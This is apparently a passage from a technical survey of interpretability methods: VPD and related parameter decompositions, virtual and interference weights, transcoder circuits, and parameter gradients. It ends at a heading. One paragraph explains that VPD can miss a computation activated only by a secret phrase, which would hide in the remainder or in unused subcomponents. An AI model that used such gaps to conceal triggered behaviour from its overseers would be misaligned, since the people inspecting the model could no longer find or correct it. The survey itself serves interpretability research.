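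*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes two problems with APD besides its memory cost. Its gradient estimates of importance are often poor, and one has to choose $k$ in advance, although nobody knows the right number for a real model. A bad choice can give a plausible but wrong answer. In one toy model, 50 neurons had learned to compute 100 simple functions. APD split the output matrix into 100 parts, roughly one per function, while the newer method found a single part of rank 50 that every input used. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute APD's answer to a badly chosen $k$.

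Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), from June 2025, splits each matrix into rank-one subcomponents. For a 768-by-3,072 matrix, each subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers instead of 2.4 million. SPD also replaces the gradients and the fixed $k$ with small networks that learn to predict how important each subcomponent is on each input. Training checks these predictions by shrinking the unimportant subcomponents by random amounts. On the five-arrow model, SPD recovered the directions almost perfectly and the lengths to within 1%, whereas APD's parts were about 10% too short.

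SPD still had two weaknesses in language models. First, removing random amounts of the supposedly unneeded subcomponents during training rarely tested the most damaging combination. After training this way, a deliberate search could find removals that made the model's predictions worse than random guesses. Second, some subcomponents did two unrelated jobs. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) introduced adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which Goodfire released in May 2026, to address both problems. VPD searches for the most damaging removals during training and adds a penalty that discourages subcomponents from combining unrelated jobs.

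### How VPD works

VPD writes each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} + E.$$

Each subcomponent reads the direction $v_c$ and writes the direction $u_c$. The directions don't have to be perpendicular, and there can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns. The remainder $E$ is whatever the subcomponents leave out, so the subcomponents and $E$ always sum exactly to the matrix. $E$ can have any rank, so it could hide a complicated computation. VPD therefore penalises the size of $E$ and requires the model to work without it.

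Every subcomponent has a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at each token position. A value of 0 means that removing the subcomponent, fully or partly, doesn't change the output, and a value of 1 means that the subcomponent has to stay. Measuring these values directly would take far too many runs, so a second network, the causal importance function, predicts them from the model's activations. Based on its dimensions, this network has about 540 million weights in the main experiment, eight times as many as the model being decomposed.

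To test the predictions, VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1,$$

and runs the model with the masked weights. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always has a mask of 1. With an importance of 0, the mask can be anything from 0 to 1. With an importance of 0.2 and $r_c = 0.5$, it is 0.6. Ideally, the output would stay the same for every possible choice of the $r_c$. Nobody can check them all, so VPD draws some at random and finds others by gradient ascent, changing the $r_c$ step by step to make the output as wrong as possible.

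Training minimises a weighted sum of five losses:

| Loss | What increases it | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | The output changes under the worst masks the search can find | 0.5 |
| Stochastic reconstruction | The output changes under random masks | 0.5 |
| Importance minimality | Many subcomponents are important at the same position | 0.0002 |
| Frequency minimality | One subcomponent is important at many positions | 0.0001 |
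| Remainder size | $E$ has large entries | 10,000,000 |

The coefficients differ so much because the losses are on very different scales. The two reconstruction losses measure KL divergence from the original model's predictions. They would be lowest if every subcomponent had an importance of 1, so the importance loss is needed to push the values down:

$$L_{\text{importance}} = \operatorname*{average}_{t} \sum_c |g_{t,c}|^p,$$

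where $t$ runs over the positions in a batch of text. The exponent $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. An importance of 0.5 costs 0.25 at first and 0.76 at the end, so the loss gradually becomes more like a count of the subcomponents in use.

This loss can't separate two jobs that share a subcomponent. Suppose that one subcomponent does job A at two positions and job B at two others. Its total cost is 4, and splitting it into two subcomponents gives $2 + 2$, which is no better. The frequency loss multiplies each cost by a logarithm that grows with use:

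$$L_{\text{frequency}} = \operatorname*{average}_{t} \sum_c |g_{t,c}|^p \log_2\!\Big(1 + \sum_{t'} |g_{t',c}|^p\Big).$$

Before averaging, the penalty is now $4 \log_2 5 = 9.3$ for the shared subcomponent and $2 \cdot 2 \log_2 3 = 6.3$ for the two separate ones together, so splitting lowers the penalty.

### Why unneeded parts must be removable in any combination

A weaker test would remove all the unneeded parts at once and check that the output stays the same. Suppose part A adds 5 to the logit of *her*, part B subtracts 5, and everything else contributes 3.

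| Parts kept | Logit of *her* |
|---|---|
| A and B | 3 |
| Neither | 3 |
| Only A | 8 |
| Only B | −2 |

Removing both parts changes nothing, so the weaker test would classify both as unneeded. But the two parts cancel each other, and removing B alone would change the model's output. Because VPD also tests the last two rows, it has to mark both parts as important.

The weaker test also allows a decomposition to memorise its inputs. Suppose a single weight of 2 is split into part A, a weight of 2 marked as important only in texts about cats; part B, the same but for dogs; and a remainder of $-2$. The parts sum to 2, and keeping only the important part always gives the right answer, but the original weight has nothing to do with cats or dogs. If B stays switched on in a text about cats while the remainder is off, the weight becomes 4, which shows that the split is false.

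This also matters in a real model. After "The princess lost", the model in the main experiment gives *her* a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that would produce this prediction. When the search used the importances directly as masks, it found a set of six, which raised the probability to 0.895. Some of the six seemed to carry femaleness forward from *princess*, and others seemed to use *lost* to predict a pronoun. But the worst masks for the remaining subcomponents cut the probability to below 0.0005. A search that included such masks kept 150 subcomponents, and the probability under the worst masks was then 0.443. The six are enough to produce *her*, but they don't include the subcomponents that lower the probability of competing words.

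But complete robustness is too much to expect. If 100 idle circuits each add 0.1 or $-0.1$ to some value, because their directions overlap slightly with those in use, the total is typically around 1 in either direction. Removing only the circuits that add $-0.1$ would make it about 5, even though no single circuit matters much. In VPD's evaluation, the search therefore has to use the same set of $r_c$ for every text in a batch, which makes it harder to exploit noise in any one of them.

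### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, leaving out the embeddings. They gave its 24 weight matrices 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were still in use after training. On average, the model needs about 205 of these, or 2.1%, at each position. Some matrices need very few. The query matrix in layer 1, for example, has 768 rows and columns but only 15 subcomponents in use.

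They then ran the model without the remainder and with various masks:

| Weights used | Loss on held-out text | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Importances used as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

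The last column gives the share of its training that the original model had completed when it reached the same loss. A loss of 2.94 instead of 2.71 means that the correct token typically gets about 79% of its former probability. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after only 11.8% of its training, so the important subcomponents may leave out much of what it learned later.

The authors reply that few other methods report this figure. The only one they found for comparison is a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features, which recovered 10% when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4, whereas VPD replaced every layer of its model. They acknowledge that the comparison is rough, because it assumes both models used their training compute about equally well. They also say they could easily have improved the last three rows by training on those masks directly, but this would have rewarded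 the sort of cheating in the cats and dogs example.

The adversarial results are a more serious problem. The search may reduce only subcomponents with an importance below 1, and the remainder, yet it does great damage if it runs for long enough:

| Search steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Setting all of the model's weight matrices to zero gives a divergence of about 67. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that much better robustness is possible, but they don't consider complete robustness desirable and have no satisfactory answer for how much is enough. They suggest asking whether anyone would ever want to make the removals that cause damage. That is reasonable for a rare combination that harms one text, but these masks were shared across 128 sequences of 512 tokens, so noise in a single text can't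 explain the damage. An importance of 0 is therefore decent evidence that one can remove a subcomponent along with a random selection of others, but weaker evidence when someone chooses the others for a purpose.

### Comparison with transcoders

A transcoder is a separately trained layer that imitates an MLP. It has many more units than the MLP but activates only a few at a time. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs at once, either with transcoders or with the important subcomponents found by VPD. When they trained each method in its usual way, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders did for the same number of active units, under three ways of counting them.

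This comparison favours VPD because VPD trains on the model's final output, while transcoders normally train to match each layer's activations. The paper therefore also tests transcoders trained on the final output. In one version, each transcoder received the original model's residual stream, and in another it received a stream that already contained errors from earlier transcoders. The table shows the rise in loss for transcoders that each replace one layer.

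| | Tested on the original stream | Tested on a stream with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on the original stream | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on a stream with errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD, importance above 0 | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

VPD's advantage disappears when transcoders train and test under the same conditions, but transcoders do far worse when the conditions change. They appear to learn to compensate for particular errors as well as to imitate the MLP. A VPD subcomponent is less able to compensate for errors because it is a piece of the original matrix and its output passes through the original nonlinear functions.

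VPD's parts were about as easy to interpret as those of ordinary transcoders in a test where a language model had to pick out the one text that didn't activate a part from several that did. VPD scored well only after importances below 0.1 were ignored.

Larger transcoders tend to split one broad feature into several narrow ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave VPD between half and four times the usual number of subcomponents, about the same number remained in use. They also found that 57% of a small transcoder's features had more than one close match in a larger decomposition of the same kind, compared with 2.7% of VPD's subcomponents. The second result is weaker than it looks, because separate VPD runs don't resemble each other closely. Between runs that differ only in their random start, the best-matching write directions have an average cosine similarity of 0.48, and whole subcomponents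 have one of 0.28. For ordinary transcoders that each replace one layer, the figure is 0.81. A match required a similarity above 0.5, so many subcomponents may have had no match.

Because the runs disagree, it is also hard to call any one decomposition *the* parts of the model. The authors are unsure how much this matters, because a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. In practice, a reading that recurs across several runs deserves more trust than one that depends on a single subcomponent from a single run.

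### Attention computations spread over several heads

Reading heads one at a time can miss a computation that several heads share. VPD splits the query matrix of a whole attention layer, so the write vector of one subcomponent has a section for every head. If $u_q^h$ and $u_k^h$ are the sections for head $h$ of a query and a key subcomponent, the pair adds

$$(v_q \cdot \hat{x}_i)\,\left(u_q^{h\top} R(\Delta)\, u_k^h\right)(v_k \cdot \hat{x}_j)$$

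to that head's attention score before the usual scaling. Here $R(\Delta)$ is the rotation for a distance of $\Delta$ tokens. The outer factors depend on the text and are the same for all heads, while the middle factor depends only on the weights and the distance. In layer 1, 15 query and 48 key subcomponents are in use, which gives 720 pairs to examine.

One pair is active at nearly every position, and its middle factor is strongest at short distances. The pair works in several heads, although someone studying single heads would probably name head 1 the "previous-token head" because it gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the pair's query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply, whereas removing other query subcomponents made little difference. The heads appear to copy mostly different information from those tokens, which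 may be why the model uses several.

Another pair links forms of *to be* and similar verbs to an earlier *it*, mainly in head 3 and less so in head 5. This pair is rather crude, since a verb late in a text can attend to an unrelated *it* from a previous sentence. A large section in several heads is only weak evidence that they share a computation, because the key subcomponent has to line up with that section in each head. The removal experiment is therefore important support for the previous-token pair.

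### The emoticon edit

A correct reading of a subcomponent should let us predict the effect of changing it. Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents in the output matrix of a layer-2 MLP that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They replaced the write direction of one of them with a multiple of the unembedding vector for "o". The model should then complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o", and its predictions after other colons should stay the same.

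The manual edit had the intended effect, with some side effects on other text. For comparison, the authors trained LoRA adapters, a standard way to fine-tune a model by making small low-rank additions to its matrices. An adapter trained on 10 examples had fewer side effects than the manual edit on the text around emoticons, but more on text in general. An adapter trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the manual edit on both.

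The authors call the example cherry-picked, since they chose a task for which the model had dedicated subcomponents. They also point out that another layer processes the new output before the final prediction, and that choosing the direction more carefully might reduce the side effects. The method has not yet beaten ordinary fine-tuning as a way to edit models when examples are available. It is more convincing as a test of the reading, because the authors derived the change from what the subcomponent seemed to do, without training on any examples of the new behaviour.

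### Scale, training data and the choice of losses

A model with 67 million parameters is tiny by current standards, and the method takes a lot of compute even at that size. Training the decomposition took about 13 billion tokens, a quarter as many as training the model itself, and each step involved the much larger importance network and several extra runs of the model. Bushnaq and colleagues expect larger models to require improvements to both the importance function and the adversarial search.

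An independent test suggests that they are right. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applied VPD to one matrix in each of three larger models. In Gemma-2-2B, a language model picked the odd text out of five only 20% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The subcomponents were also repetitive. For a typical pair, 44% of the tokens that activated either subcomponent activated both.

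Their own method, ASPD, scored 62% with an overlap of 3%. It ties each weight component to one feature of the model's activations and trains the components to reproduce the output of the matrix itself, so the training signal doesn't have to pass through all the later layers. Adding this local signal to VPD helped, but VPD still did worse than ASPD. The comparison may not show VPD at its best, because it comes from the designers of a rival method and VPD needs careful tuning for each new model. Unlike VPD, ASPD doesn't require its components to add up to the original weights or to be removable in any combination. Cao and colleagues tried adding both requirements, with mixed or negative effects. It is therefore unclear whether a large model can yet be decomposed into readable components that also meet VPD's stricter guarantees.

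Like the J-lens, VPD depends on a sample of text and can miss a computation that runs only after a secret phrase. If the sample didn't include the phrase, the weights behind the computation would seem removable throughout the sample. They would end up in the remainder or among the 28,940 unused subcomponents, where nobody would have a reason to look. They would still be part of the sum, which is an advantage over a transcoder, but VPD wouldn't identify them.

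The losses build in further assumptions. VPD assumes that a model uses only some of its mechanisms on each input, and its frequency loss penalizes constantly active parts, although training kept a few, such as the previous-token pair. If the importance loss's coefficient is too large, the decomposition stops reproducing the model, and if it is too small, too many subcomponents are active at once. The VPD paper says that its choice of losses is uncertain and that the field lacks a principled measure of how simple a part is. Its best defence is that the adversarial test doesn't depend on how the parts were found, so others can use it to compare decompositions trained with different losses.

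### Sparse Weight Decomposition

Sparse Weight Decomposition, from August 2026, has a different idea of what makes a part simple. It writes a matrix as a product of two sparse matrices, in which most entries are zero:

$$W \approx AB = \sum_c a_c\, b_c^{\top},$$

where $a_c$ is a column of $A$ and $b_c^{\top}$ is a row of $B$. Each part is again a rank-one matrix, but it reads from a few coordinates and writes to a few others. VPD's parts can involve every coordinate, as long as the model rarely needs them.

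This greatly reduces the resources the method needs. When it replaced single matrices, it matched the accuracy of transcoders and other strong methods with less than 1% of their training data. One variant uses no data at all, so it can't overlook a computation just because no sampled input triggered it. The method has also worked on a model with 27 billion parameters, about 400 times as many as the model VPD decomposed. At the same accuracy, it accounted for the tested tasks with fewer parts and connections than the alternatives. Replacing all the attention and MLP matrices at once also worked, but only after the nonzero entries were trained further.

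A part with few connections doesn't necessarily have a clear meaning, and Cao and colleagues consider the method's interpretability limited. One possible reason is that the coordinates of the residual stream are largely arbitrary. Rotating the stream by 45 degrees turns the read vector $(1, 0)$ into $(0.71, 0.71)$, which is no longer sparse, although the model can still compute the same thing. On the side of a matrix that connects to MLP neurons, each coordinate is a neuron, so a short list of connections is more likely to be meaningful.

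## Following connections between components

Reading one component shows what it reads from the residual stream and what it writes there. Most behaviours involve several components, so one also needs to know which of them pass information to which. The model file has no entry for the connection between a neuron in layer 5 and one in layer 20, but we can calculate it, because both neurons use the same residual stream. Elhage and colleagues call the result a virtual weight. It is the product of the earlier component's output weights and the later component's input weights, which for two neurons is a single dot product:

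$$V = w_{\text{in}}^{\text{later}} \cdot w_{\text{out}}^{\text{earlier}}.$$

Suppose the earlier neuron has the output vector $(1, -2, 0)$ and the later one has the input vector $(0.5, -1, 3)$, with the normalisation gain already folded in. The virtual weight is their dot product, $0.5 + 2 + 0 = 2.5$. If the earlier neuron's activation is 4, it adds 10 to the later neuron's input sum, ignoring the rescaling by normalisation. A gated neuron has a second virtual weight, computed with $w_{\text{gate}}$. If the two neurons act at different token positions, an attention head has to carry the information between them, and the virtual weight becomes $w_{\text{in}}^{\top} W_{OV}\, w_{\text{out}}$, multiplied on each input by the head's attention share.

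In Llama-3.1-8B, the direct paths between neurons in different layers give about 204 billion virtual weights, although the model stores only 8 billion weights. That is too many for anyone to read, and starting with the largest can be misleading.

### Why a large virtual weight may mean nothing

Suppose a model stores three concepts in two dimensions, as arrows 120 degrees apart: $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$. Its only task is to copy each concept to its own output. The virtual weights from the three inputs to the three outputs are the dot products of the arrows:

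$$W^{\top} W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The task needs only the three 1s. The values of $-0.5$ exist only because the arrows overlap. As with the five arrows earlier, a ReLU removes the effect of this overlap when one concept is active but can fail to do so when several are.

| Active concepts | Outputs before the ReLU | Outputs after the ReLU |
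|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

These interference weights never help, and they do harm whenever concepts occur together. Someone who saw only the matrix could easily conclude that the model had learned to make the three concepts compete.

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah and colleagues discuss two definitions of interference. The first is the difference between the actual weight and the weight the model would have if it had room for every concept. The second is based on whether removing the weight makes the loss worse. The two definitions agree in the toy setting, but applying the first to a real model would require training an enormous table of ideal weights. In a toy model with 100 concepts in 20 dimensions, they found that the useful weights were positive in two separate training runs,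 while the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. In a harder toy model, where the useful weights had many different sizes, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so no size threshold could separate them.

A rough calculation shows how bad this can get in a large model. In a stream of 4,096 dimensions, the largest accidental dot product between one unit-length direction and 10 million random ones is about 0.08. A real connection of strength 0.05 would be weaker than about 14,000 of the accidental ones.

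### A small transformer with every connection written out

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured interference weights in a trained transformer with one layer, four attention heads, a 256-dimensional residual stream and 2.9 million weights. The model has no normalisation, so every path through it is a fixed product of matrices. They replaced its 1,024 MLP neurons with a transcoder's 4,096 features, hoping the features would have clearer meanings. They carried the transcoder's errors along separately, so the output matches the original model's.

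An input is one of 4,096 tokens at one of 1,024 positions. Tokens and positions have separate entries, which gives 5,120 possible inputs and the following virtual weights:

| Path | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Inputs to logits | 21.0 million |
| Inputs to features | 21.0 million |
| Features to logits | 16.8 million |
| Inputs to logits through the heads' OV matrices | 83.9 million |
| Inputs to features through the heads' OV matrices | 83.9 million |
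| Attention scores between pairs of inputs (QK) | 104.9 million |
| Total | 331.4 million |

The training text includes some paper titles in capitals, and the model can complete "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E". The last token before the "E" is "IN", and its largest direct weight to any logit is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The highest-scoring token is " Mrs" on the direct path as a whole, "ely" on the attention path, and "ATION" on the MLP path. The model gets the word right because "E" scores fairly well on all three.

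### Effectiveness and helpfulness

To separate weights like the one to "utions" from useful ones, Turner and colleagues use two measures. Effectiveness is how much a weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. It estimates the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the weight:

$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname*{average}_{\text{text}}\left[\operatorname{Var}_p(a)\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname*{average}_{\text{text}}\left[a^{\top} F a\right], \qquad F = \operatorname{diag}(p) - p p^{\top}.$$

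Here $p$ holds the predicted probabilities, $a$ lists what the weight adds to each logit, and $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the predictions are to the logits. The variance is zero if the weight adds the same amount to every logit, as it should be, because softmax ignores such a change. For a weight $w$ that leads straight to the logit of token $j$, the formula becomes

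$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2 \operatorname*{average}_{\text{text}}\left[s^2\, p_j (1 - p_j)\right],$$

where $s$ is the activation of the source. A weight therefore scores highly only if its target is a plausible next token when its source is active.

Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when one removes the weight, so a negative value means that the weight does harm. For a weight to a logit it is

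$$\text{helpfulness}(w) = \operatorname*{average}_{\text{text}}\left[\log\!\left(1 - p_j\,(1 - e^{-sw})\right) + s w \cdot \mathbf{1}(j \text{ comes next})\right].$$

The last factor is 1 when token $j$ comes next and 0 otherwise. If $j$ never comes next, only the logarithm remains, which is always negative for a positive weight. The weight from "IN" to "utions" can therefore only make predictions worse. The table compares two invented weights at positions where their source is active with $s = 1$.

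| | Larger weight | Smaller weight |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | 0.5 |
| Predicted probability of the target | 0.0001 | 0.3 |
| How often the target comes next | Never | 30% of the time |
| Effectiveness | 0.0002 | 0.026 |
| Helpfulness | −0.00009 | 0.024 |

The smaller weight is about 130 times as effective. It lowers the loss by 0.37 when its target comes next and raises it by 0.13 otherwise. Real weights also tend to help on some tokens and hurt on others, so it takes a lot of text to find out which effect is larger. Turner and colleagues used about 537 million tokens to measure effectiveness and a billion to estimate helpfulness.

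Weights that lead to a feature need more care, because the gradient is zero for any weight that keeps the feature switched off. These weights were assessed by recalculating the feature without each one instead of by using a gradient.

### Which weights matter

The weight from "IN" to "utions" has about a thousandth of the effectiveness of the strongest weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, and the other top tokens are also plausible endings in capitals.

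A feature's largest weights are sometimes useful. For example, the largest weights of a transcoder feature that responds to Chinese text promote the Chinese full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters. But the largest weights of a feature for French word endings promote Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness instead of size moves the Arabic tokens down the list, though some harmful weights remain among the helpful ones.

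Across the whole model, helpful and harmful weights occur at every size. Effectiveness separates them better, but only among the most effective weights. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective were all helpful, those in the middle were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the least effective made almost no difference to the loss. Within each of the six groups, the most effective helpful weight scored at least ten times higher than any harmful one.

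Many weights are also easy to remove. Turner and colleagues deleted weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

| Weights removed | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

A rise of 0.07 means the correct token typically keeps about 93% of its former probability. Removing 99% leaves roughly as many weights as the original model has, but does serious damage.

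This still leaves a model too large for anyone to read. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% helped on average and 12.7% had no effect. If the sample is representative, about 158 million virtual weights are helpful. Most help very little, and the most helpful 2.4% of all virtual weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness. But those 2.4% are still 8 million weights, nearly three times as many as the original model has, and removing all the others together could do more damage than expected from measuring each weight separately.

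Turner and colleagues doubt that a better score would shorten the list much. They suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units. Suppose each of 100 French tokens makes each of 100 others more likely by the same amount. Describing this token by token takes 10,000 helpful weights, but adding a single unit for "French" between the two groups reduces that to 200.

The exact percentages may not hold for larger models. This model trained on only about 98 million tokens, and its loss was still falling when training stopped. Some of its transcoder features were also polysemantic. The "utions" example is more robust because it involves only tokens and logits, not the transcoder.

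### When two paths cancel

Even a large weight on a path the model uses all the time can be misleading. One feature in the same model is active on newlines, most strongly in lists of declarations in computer code. But its largest positive input weights come from positions in the text, which suggests that it responds to where a token is, and its weight from the newline token is small.

But position also reaches the feature through attention. For example, if a position adds 3 directly and $-2.9$ through attention, its total contribution is 0.1. In the real model, the two contributions almost exactly offset each other, so position adds a roughly constant amount, at most about 30% of the amount required to activate the feature.

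The most effective weights, by contrast, include the newline weight and several strongly negative weights from other whitespace tokens. Attention detects that the text is code from tokens such as "public" and ");", and contributes about equally to the feature for newlines and other whitespace. The negative weights then cancel this contribution for everything except newlines. Suppose that the feature needs a total of 4 to activate and attention contributes 5. A newline with a direct weight of 0.2 brings the total to 5.2, which activates the feature, while a space with a direct weight of $-3$ brings it to 2, which is too low.

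### What transcoders contribute

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, showed how to trace connections between transcoder features. A feature has an encoder vector, which it reads, and a decoder vector, which it writes. The direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one is

$$\underbrace{a_{\text{earlier}}}_{\text{changes with the input}} \times \underbrace{\left(f_{\text{dec}}^{\text{earlier}} \cdot f_{\text{enc}}^{\text{later}}\right)}_{\text{virtual weight}}.$$

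Sparse autoencoders don't allow this separation across an MLP, because their features on either side are connected through thousands of nonlinear neurons, so the strength of the connection changes with the input. An experiment on one sentence might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature, but not whether English surnames do the same. The virtual weights cover every earlier feature at once. Dunefsky and colleagues also projected encoder vectors onto the token embeddings. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are mostly endings of Polish and other European surnames.

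Neurons have fixed virtual weights too, so the main reason to use a transcoder is that its features should have clearer meanings. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, give reasons to doubt how much this helps. In 13 open transcoders, they found many features that were each a near copy of one neuron. In late layers, these near copies often accounted for about half or more of all feature activations. They also compared each transcoder's slopes with those of the MLP it imitates. In Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3, and the near copies alone gave the same similarity. The remaining features reached only about 0.05 and mostly did not reappear when training used a different random seed.

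A connection to one of those remaining features may therefore reflect the transcoder rather than the model. Transcoder features still capture some things that neurons don't. In a test on 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature really responded to the phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron almost never did.

### Weighting connections by use

Calculating effectiveness and helpfulness for every connection in a large model takes too much compute. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used corrections that need less compute for an 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each feature in their cross-layer transcoders reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The virtual weight between two features is the dot product of the target's encoder vector with the sum of everything the source writes before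 the target's layer.

One feature in the smaller model promotes the names of games. Many of its largest virtual weights connected it to features that had nothing to do with games. A simple correction is to multiply each virtual weight $V_{ij}$, from source $i$ to target $j$, by the source's average activation, counting only tokens where the target is also active. This is expected residual attribution (ERA):

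$$V^{\text{ERA}}_{ij} = \operatorname{average}\left[\mathbf{1}(a_j > 0)\, a_i\right] V_{ij}.$$

Weak activations are often polysemantic, so a second version, target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), gives more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active:

$$V^{\text{TWERA}}_{ij} = \frac{\operatorname{average}[a_i\, a_j]}{\operatorname{average}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}.$$

Suppose that a target is active on 20 of 1,000 tokens, always with an activation of 2, and has four possible sources:

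| Source | Virtual weight | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never active with the target | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Activation of 4 on half of the target's tokens | 0.5 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Activation of 30 on every token | 0.05 | 0.03 | 1.5 |
| Switches the target off whenever it is active | −2 | 0 | 0 |

Both measures correctly remove the first source. The third source moves to the top despite its tiny virtual weight, because it is always active. The fourth scores zero because it keeps the target off, so the two are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues report that TWERA has both problems in practice. It can give high scores to connections with very small virtual weights, and it handles inhibition badly. Even so, many more of the game feature's top connections made sense after the correction.

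Their other remedy was to study only features that matter for one narrow task. They ran the model on 10,000 addition problems and kept the features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the connections between these features were interpretable. For example, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 promoted answers ending in 5. This only shows what the connections do in addition, and the same features may have other uses.

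Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, tried to avoid depending on a large text sample. Their WeightLens method keeps only unusually strong connections, uses them to list tokens that should activate a feature, and runs the model to check each token. This gave a confirmed description for 58.8% of transcoder features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. Many of the others probably depend on context, which a list of single tokens can't capture. The check also covers only the tokens that activate a feature, so it can't detect an interference weight between a feature and the logits.

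One could also train transcoders to have few connections in the first place, which is less drastic than training a whole model with mostly zero weights. *Sparsely Connected Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Drori, 2025) did this for the six-layer model Pythia-70M by learning which virtual weights to switch off. The remaining connections often made sense, but a typical feature still had about 100 of them in the version Drori examined, and many features stopped activating altogether during training.

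### The order of work

1. **Compute the virtual weights of one component.** A neuron in the 20th layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 272,384 neurons in the layers before it, which is a manageable list. The calculation should include paths through attention heads, since they can cancel the direct ones.

2. **Filter the list by use.** For connections to logits, effectiveness is affordable, because one can collect the average of $s^2 p_j (1 - p_j)$ while running the model on text and multiply by $\tfrac{1}{2} w^2$ afterwards. For connections between internal components, ERA or TWERA is a reasonable substitute, with a separate look at large negative weights. As with the J-lens and VPD, the text should cover the situations of interest.

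3. **Interpret what is left, and measure helpfulness for the few connections that the explanation depends on.** This means subtracting the connection's contribution while the model runs. One can't simply delete it from the model file, because changing any of the stored weights behind a virtual weight would change many other connections as well.

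## Reading the gradient of a single component

A component's parameter gradient shows how training on a chosen text would change its weights next. For a short text, the gradient of a weight matrix can be decomposed into a few pairs of vectors. In an MLP, one vector of each pair lies in the residual stream, so vocabulary projection can turn it into a list of tokens.

### Errors times inputs

Take a matrix $W$ that turns an input $x$ into an output $y = Wx$. The error vector $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $y$, which makes it an activation gradient. The weight $W_{ij}$ affects the loss only through $y_i$, and raising the weight by a small amount raises $y_i$ by $x_j$ times that amount. The slope for this weight is therefore $\delta_i x_j$. A model applies the same matrix at every token $t$, so the contributions of the tokens add up:

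$$G = \frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \sum_t \delta_t\, x_t^{\top}.$$

Each term is a rank-one matrix, so the rank of the gradient is at most the number of tokens.

For a single token with $x = (1, 2)$ and $\delta = (0.5, -1)$, the gradient is

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 1 \\ -1 & -2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A training step of size $\eta = 0.1$ changes $W$ by $-0.1\,G$. The output on any input $x'$ then changes by

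$$-\eta\, G x' = -\eta\,(x \cdot x')\,\delta.$$

On the original input, $x \cdot x = 5$, so the output changes by $(-0.25, 0.5)$. The input $(2, -1)$ is at right angles to $x$, so its output doesn't change. The input $(1, 0)$ has a dot product of 1 with $x$, so its output changes by $(-0.05, 0.1)$. The input vector thus determines which later inputs the step affects, and the error vector determines how their outputs change.

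This makes the gradient of a short text much easier to read. An MLP matrix in GPT-2 medium has about 4.2 million weights, but for a six-token prompt, six pairs of vectors (30,720 numbers in total) describe its gradient exactly. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) checked the gradient's rank on 100 prompts in GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B. The rank equalled the number of tokens more than 98.5% of the time, except in the last MLP, where it was always 1. The paper measured the loss only on the word after the prompt, and no attention head follows the last MLP, so only the final token has an error there.

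### Backward Lens

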